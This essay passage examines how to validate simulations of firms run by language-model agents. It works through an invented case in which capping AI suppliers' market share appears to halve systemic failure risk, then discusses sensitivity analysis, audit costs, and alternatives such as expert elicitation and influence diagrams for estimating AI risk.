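Suppose a team simulates 10,000 firms run by language-model agents, with two AI suppliers each serving half the firms. The team then tests a rule that no supplier may serve more than 25% of firms, so four suppliers serve a quarter each. In the simulation, the rule cuts the chance of a systemic failure from 7.2% to 3.6% a year. The team concludes that limiting how many firms rely on one AI supplier halves the chance of a systemic failure. This example is invented, but a real finding would need the same checks.

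The description could be ready within weeks. It should define "systemic" as more than 60% of firms stopping work, and say what counts as relying on a supplier. It should also say how the limit works. Li and Tao warn that a simulation may represent a policy only as an instruction in the agents' prompts, and agents that read about a limit may not behave like firms that have to obey one. The description should also state what happens when the program can't interpret an agent's answer. If the firm then keeps its current supplier, the simulated market will look more resistant to change than it is.

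Outsiders could check the code within a month or two. For example, they could turn off the spread of failures between firms and confirm that the failure of a supplier with 25% of the market stops exactly 25% of firms.

The baseline can be calculated in an afternoon. Suppose each supplier has a 2% chance a year of a failure that stops all its customers, and there is also a 3.4% chance a year of a fault that stops every supplier at once. Suppose also that each failed firm brings down 0.9 others on average, so R is 0.9. Without the limit, one supplier's failure stops 74% of firms, by the earlier formula for cascades that start with a shared supplier, so either supplier can cause a systemic failure. The chance that nothing goes wrong in a year is 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.966, or 92.8%, which leaves a 7.2% chance of a systemic failure. With the limit, one supplier's failure stops 54% of firms, which is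 below the 60% threshold for a systemic failure. A systemic failure then requires the shared fault or two suppliers failing in the same year, which has a 3.6% chance.

This calculation reproduces the team's result without any simulated managers, so the managers add nothing to it. To be useful, the simulation would have to predict something the formula can't, such as which firms switch suppliers and how quickly.

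The calculation also shows what the sensitivity analysis should cover first:

| Assumption changed | Yearly chance without the limit | Yearly chance with the limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.2% | 3.6% |
| "Systemic" means more than half of firms | 7.2% | 10.9% |
| R is 1.1 instead of 0.9 | 7.2% | 10.9% |
| No fault ever stops every supplier | 4.0% | 0.2% |
| Such a fault has a 20% chance a year | 23.2% | 20.2% |
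| The new suppliers resell the old suppliers' models | 7.2% | 7.2% |

If systemic failure means that more than half of firms stop, the limit makes it more likely, because any of four suppliers, rather than two, can now cause it. The same happens if R is 1.1, since one failure then stops 62% of firms. A team could discover all this in a few days, but it couldn't find out within a year whether the real R is 0.9 or 1.1, because researchers would have to observe thousands of links to failed firms.

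The last row shows a rival model in which the two new companies sell access to the old suppliers' systems under their own names, so the failure of one old supplier still stops half the firms. A regulator could probably check that assumption within a year by requiring new suppliers to disclose whose models they use. Another rival model might assume that smaller suppliers spend less on safety and fail more often. Testing it would mean comparing the records of large and small suppliers, which would take longer if serious failures are rare.

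The team could register predictions about ordinary outages, which should be far more frequent than catastrophic ones. Before each quarter, it might predict what share of a supplier's customers will stop work during an outage, how many will switch to a substitute, and how many firms that don't use the supplier will be affected. Outsiders could compare these predictions with those of a simple rule that the next outage will resemble the last. But firms that cope for three hours may not cope for three weeks, so accurate predictions of ordinary outages would be weak evidence that the simulation can predict a catastrophe.

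Nobody could check the headline figure this way. Even if a country adopted the limit and had no systemic failure for 60 years, that record would favour a yearly failure chance of 3.6% over one of 7.2% by only about 10 to 1.

The team could promise to drop the claim if most new suppliers turn out to depend on the old ones, or if the failure of a small supplier often stops many firms that don't use it. Evidence on both might be available within a year.

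On the Audit Card's terms, the finding looks limited in scope, since the assumptions that reverse it are facts about the economy, not details of the prompts. The team could still defend the narrower claim that, if the suppliers are independent, the limit reduces the share of firms damaged by a single supplier's failure from 74% to 54% at R = 0.9 and from 79% to 62% at R = 1.1. The limit also doubles the number of suppliers that can fail.

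### What the checks would cost

Running the simulation is the expensive part. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 7.2% to 3.6%, the team would need about 600 runs with the limit and 600 without it. Larooij and Törnberg estimate that a run with 100 agents and a capable language model costs $100. At that rate, a run with 10,000 firms would cost about $10,000, and all 1,200 runs about $12 million. If each agent stood for 100 firms, the 1,200 runs would cost $120,000. TRAILS has 13 dimensions of design and wording. Testing two alternatives on each, one at a time, would take 27 versions of this smaller simulation, counting the original, and cost about $3.2 million. Repeating everything with four language models would cost about $13 million. With the cheapest model, at $5 a run, the 27 versions would cost about $160,000, but the team would have to show that the model's choices are good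 enough.

Ye and colleagues respond to the objection that small laboratories lack the resources for full audits. They argue that weaker claims need smaller audits, and that researchers can concentrate on the choices most likely to matter and state what they left untested. This is a good answer for exploratory work, but it helps a team advising a government much less, because policy claims need the largest audit.

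The team could save money by testing most versions with coded rules and using language models only for the few that seem decisive. Onggo and colleagues say that a fast statistical approximation, like those used in calibration, can also replace the simulation during a sensitivity analysis. Documentation takes less work. Downes and colleagues say they needed only one configuration file and a results section to describe their own study, though they haven't measured how much work it would take others.

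### What else could a researcher do?

Researchers could ask experts instead of running a simulation. Carlsmith's 2022 report on whether power-seeking AI threatens humanity breaks the question into steps, and several reviewers gave their own probability for each. According to *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk*, their answers implied a median 9.15% chance of catastrophe, but they disagreed greatly. A curve fitted to their answers suggests that about one expert in ten would put the risk above 17%. The post also mentions an exercise in which superforecasters, people with a good record of predicting events, debated AI risk with specialists. Afterwards they still disagreed about the risk, although they agreed on many predictions about AI itself, so scoring their shorter-term predictions may not show whose view of the risk is better.

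The post recommends influence diagrams, which show how each uncertain quantity depends on others. Its model follows Carlsmith's six steps, including that developers can build AI systems that plan and understand their strategic position, that they have strong reasons to do so, and that safe versions are much harder to build than dangerous ones. The user enters a probability for each step, and the model multiplies them. If each is 60%, the risk is about 5%. At 70% it is about 12%, and at 80% about 26%.

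This makes it easy for two people to see where they disagree. The post gives an encouraging example from California, where 22 organisations had argued for decades about what to do with old oil platforms. After analysts introduced a model, 20 of the organisations agreed on one plan. That is evidence that a model can help people agree, but not that the plan was right. The diagram also can't show whether its steps are the right ones, and some of Carlsmith's reviewers were reluctant to accept his steps.

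By the post's standard, publishing a model's code isn't enough to make it transparent, because people who know the subject must be able to follow what the model does, and they may not be able to read a program. An official could understand the afternoon's calculation about AI suppliers and change any number in it, but few officials could do that with a simulation of 10,000 managers. However, a simulation could include managers who panic, which the calculation can't.

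Historical cases do include such reactions, even ones that no modeller thought of, such as the 2008 run on money-market funds. But historians usually have few comparable cases and know how each one ended, and none comes from an economy in which AI systems do most of the work.

Small experiments with AI agents are the easiest of these methods to check, because researchers can repeat them and register their predictions in advance. As Vaccaro notes, such experiments matter more now that AI agents negotiate and make decisions on people's behalf. For the supplier question, volunteer firms could switch off their AI supplier for an hour and record which work stops. This would give one of the numbers used in both the formula and the simulation, but it wouldn't show what happens when thousands of firms lose the same supplier at once and all try to buy the same substitute.

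### Is there time to validate?

Li and Tao make much of the sceptic's case. They write that researchers rarely have a real course of events to compare with a simulated society, and that weak validation can lead to brittle or biased recommendations. Downes and colleagues add that AI companies update their models without notice, so even a perfect description can't guarantee that anyone can reproduce the result. These points suggest, though neither team says so, that validation may take longer than a decision allows. The supplier example supports this inference, because the checks that would fit into a year could expose serious mistakes but could not confirm the headline figure.

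Advocates reply that the alternatives have the same problem. Epstein argued that people who reject an explicit model are using a hidden one. The post on influence diagrams says that experts' estimates of AI risk are poorly calibrated and that averaging them is unlikely to give a credible basis for a decision. Ye and colleagues think simulations can do more than suggest hypotheses. They think claims that hold up in an audit across several leading language models deserve more weight than claims that don't, even if the evidence is still weaker than a study of people. None of these sources compares the methods' track records on the same AI question, so the claim that simulation is no worse validated than the alternatives is also an inference.

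If this is true, it is a reason not to rule out simulations, but it doesn't justify spending millions on one. Checking the definition and doing the afternoon's calculation, the two quickest checks, revealed most of the problems with the supplier finding. A team with a month could do those first, ask regulators whose models the new suppliers use, and pay for language-model agents only if the answer still depended on how managers behave. A government could also act on weaker evidence if it can easily reverse the decision. For example, it can raise a limit on market share if the new suppliers prove unreliable, though the firms that had to switch would not get their money back.
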